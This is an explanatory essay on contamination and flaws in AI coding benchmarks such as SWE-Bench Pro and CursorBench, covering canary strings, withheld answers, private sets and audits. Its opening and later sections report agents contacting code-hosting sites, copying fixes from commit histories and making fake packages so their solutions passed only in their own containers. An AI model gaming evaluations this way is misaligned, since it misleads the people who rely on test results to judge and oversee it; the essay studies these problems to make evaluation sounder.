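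Dan and colleagues blocked all network connections except the one to the model. With the network open, 32 of 642 runs of Claude Opus 5 had contacted code-hosting sites. They also applied each patch to a fresh copy of the project before grading it. Some agents that couldn't download a package had made a fake one outside their patch, so their solutions passed in their own containers but failed in fresh ones.

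### The rise from 23.3% to 80.3%

In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported that the best score on the public part of SWE-Bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Models became better at programming in that time, but several other things also changed.

The 23.3% came from runs with the tight limits on turns and cost. When Scale relaxed those limits, GPT-5's score at high effort rose from 25.9% to 41.8% without any change to the model. The software that connects a model to its tools also affects scores. CAIS found that GPT-5 scored 25 points higher with OpenAI's Codex than with a basic terminal.

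The public tasks had also been online since September 2025, so later models may have trained on them, and agents may have looked up answers during the test. We can't subtract these effects from the total one by one because they overlap. For example, an agent with more turns also has more time to search for the fix.

Scale could separate ability from exposure to the published tasks by running the old and new models on both the public and held-out parts under the same conditions. Suppose the score rose from 23% to 80% on the public part and from 23% to 65% on the held-out part. Seeing the published tasks could then explain about 15 points of the 57-point rise on the public part, but not the other 42. Some of those 42 points could still come from training on the held-out projects' public code.

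Faulty tasks make the rise even harder to interpret. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the public tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks. Agents then investigated them, with a researcher making the final judgment, and confirmed 200 as broken. A separate review with five engineers per task confirmed 249. As in SWE-bench Verified, some tests required details missing from the task description. Others checked so little that an incomplete solution could pass.

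The engineers named weak tests as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark. That leaves roughly a quarter of the tasks in which the flaws mostly count against a correct solution. A model relying only on the information in the task might therefore score no higher than about 75%. A score of 80.3% could mean that the model had seen some answers, or that it had guessed what the maintainers wanted, as a good programmer sometimes can. OpenAI withdrew its February recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from commit histories.

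Dan and colleagues have since repaired 391 tasks and discarded 89, leaving 642. Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of these with the history removed and the network closed, so the best models can score very highly without looking anything up. But the original fixes are older than the models, and Dan and colleagues acknowledge that closing the network doesn't prevent models from memorising fixes during training.

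### Canary strings, passwords and withheld answers

A canary string is a unique marker that the builder puts in every test file. Developers can search their training data for it and drop the files that contain it. Outsiders can also ask a model to complete the string. If the string has 32 random hexadecimal characters, the chance of guessing it is about 1 in $3 \times 10^{38}$, so a model that reproduces it has almost certainly seen it. That doesn't prove the model saw the test files, since people may have quoted the string elsewhere.

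Canary strings work only if developers filter for them and nobody removes them. They are especially weak for files from GitHub, because the original files don't contain the string. A developer could filter out every copy of the benchmark and still train on the same code from the original project. Canary strings do protect whatever the builder wrote, such as new task descriptions or tests. In a raw-file test, the builder also has to leave the string out of the loss calculation.

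Encrypting the files, or putting them in a password-protected archive, prevents crawlers from reading them even if the password is on the download page. This mainly prevents accidental collection. Anyone can unpack the archive and upload the contents, and an agent with internet access could follow the same instructions as a human user. As with canary strings, the original code on GitHub stays readable.

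Another defence is to publish the tasks but withhold the gold patches and tests. The builder or a trusted operator then has to grade every solution. Withholding the answer isn't possible for raw files, where the text of the file is itself the answer. For repository tasks, it achieves little if the fix is already in the public project.

It is more effective to have programmers write new solutions that never go into the project. *SWE-at-Scale* (2026) describes DeepSWE, a benchmark built this way, with 113 original tasks in 91 open-source repositories. The set is probably so small because of the cost of writing the tasks. Its solutions will stay unseen only as long as nobody publishes them where a crawler or an agent can find them.

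### Limited submissions and rolling replacement

Even if nobody sees the answers, repeated scoring gradually turns a test set into a validation set. Suppose a developer submits 20 versions of an agent to a 731-task benchmark. Each version has a true success rate of 60%, and which tasks it solves is purely random. A single score has a standard error of 1.8 points, so the best of the 20 scores will be about 3.4 points too high on average. With only three submissions, the expected excess is 1.5 points. Real versions of an agent tend to solve the same tasks, which makes the effect smaller, but a developer who studies the failures can raise the score by more than chance would.

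Morph describes a case in which a user submitted a result of 570 solved tasks out of 731 to Scale and then asked the company not to publish it. Seven of the solutions came after earlier failures on the same tasks, and 371 attempts contained traces of later versions of the projects or of public tests. A submission limit wouldn't have prevented this, since anyone can run a public benchmark on their own machines as often as they like. Limits are useful only when the builder also keeps the tests private.

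Live benchmarks such as SWE-rebench use rolling replacement to limit how long a leak matters. The builder retires old tasks and adds new ones, so models have less time to train on each task. The builder also needs to check the quality of each new batch and run a few older models on it to see whether its tasks are harder or easier than earlier ones.

### Private code and the Cursor case

Private code offers the strongest protection, because a crawler can't collect it and an agent can't find the fix online. Jain points out that agents can also keep their internet access and work as they normally would. But the protection lasts only while the people who train the model don't have the code.

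Cursor evaluates its models on CursorBench, its own benchmark, which is built on private code. Its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), for example, reports strong results on CursorBench alongside scores on public benchmarks. In July 2026, Cursor released Grok 4.5, which it had trained jointly with SpaceXAI. A footnote to *Introducing Grok 4.5* discloses that the training data had accidentally included an earlier snapshot of Cursor's codebase. This gave the model an advantage on CursorBench, but Cursor didn't know how large it was.

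Cursor left the CursorBench score out of the announcement, removed the snapshot from the data for future models, and began a larger update of the benchmark. Cursor later reported a result for Grok 4.7 on CursorBench 4.1. The company handled the disclosure well, but outsiders had little chance of finding the leak themselves because they had neither the training data nor the private test files. The risk of a leak was also higher than usual because the company that owned the test code was helping to train the model.

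Coding tools can also send private code to a model developer without the builder's knowledge. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Grok’s CLI caught uploading all your local files to the cloud* reports that Grok's command-line tool copied users' codebases, including Git history, to cloud storage without asking. A builder who had used this tool on a private test set could no longer be sure where the files were, though an upload doesn't mean that anyone trained on them. The commercial part of SWE-Bench Pro raises a less severe form of this concern, because every test of a model that runs on a company's servers sends that company some of the startups' code.

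### Checking a set that outsiders can't see

Outsiders could find flaws in SWE-Bench Pro because they could inspect its public tasks. OpenAI audited the benchmark, and *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes one person's review of the whole public set, which found 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable. Scale built the commercial tasks in much the same way, so they may have similar flaws, but outsiders can't inspect them.

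Hidden flaws in the tasks could produce a gap that looks like contamination. Suppose a model has seen neither the public nor the private tasks, and it solves 60% of the sound tasks and none of the broken ones. If 25% of the public tasks and 40% of the private tasks are broken, it scores 45% on the public set and 36% on the private set.

Outsiders also can't judge whether a private set is a fair sample or whether its owner graded it correctly. Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy, objects that Cursor hasn't published CursorBench 3.1's tasks, the number of tasks or the grading software. An owner that also sells models could unintentionally favour them, for example by choosing tasks that resemble its own training exercises.

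The owner can make a private set easier to trust without publishing it. An independent reviewer could inspect a random sample of tasks under a confidentiality agreement. If the reviewer finds no broken tasks among 60, the $3/n$ rule gives 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of the whole set are broken. The owner can also publish a cryptographic commitment to the tasks before testing any models, which would reveal any later changes. After retiring tasks, the owner can release them with the models' old solutions so that others can check the grading.
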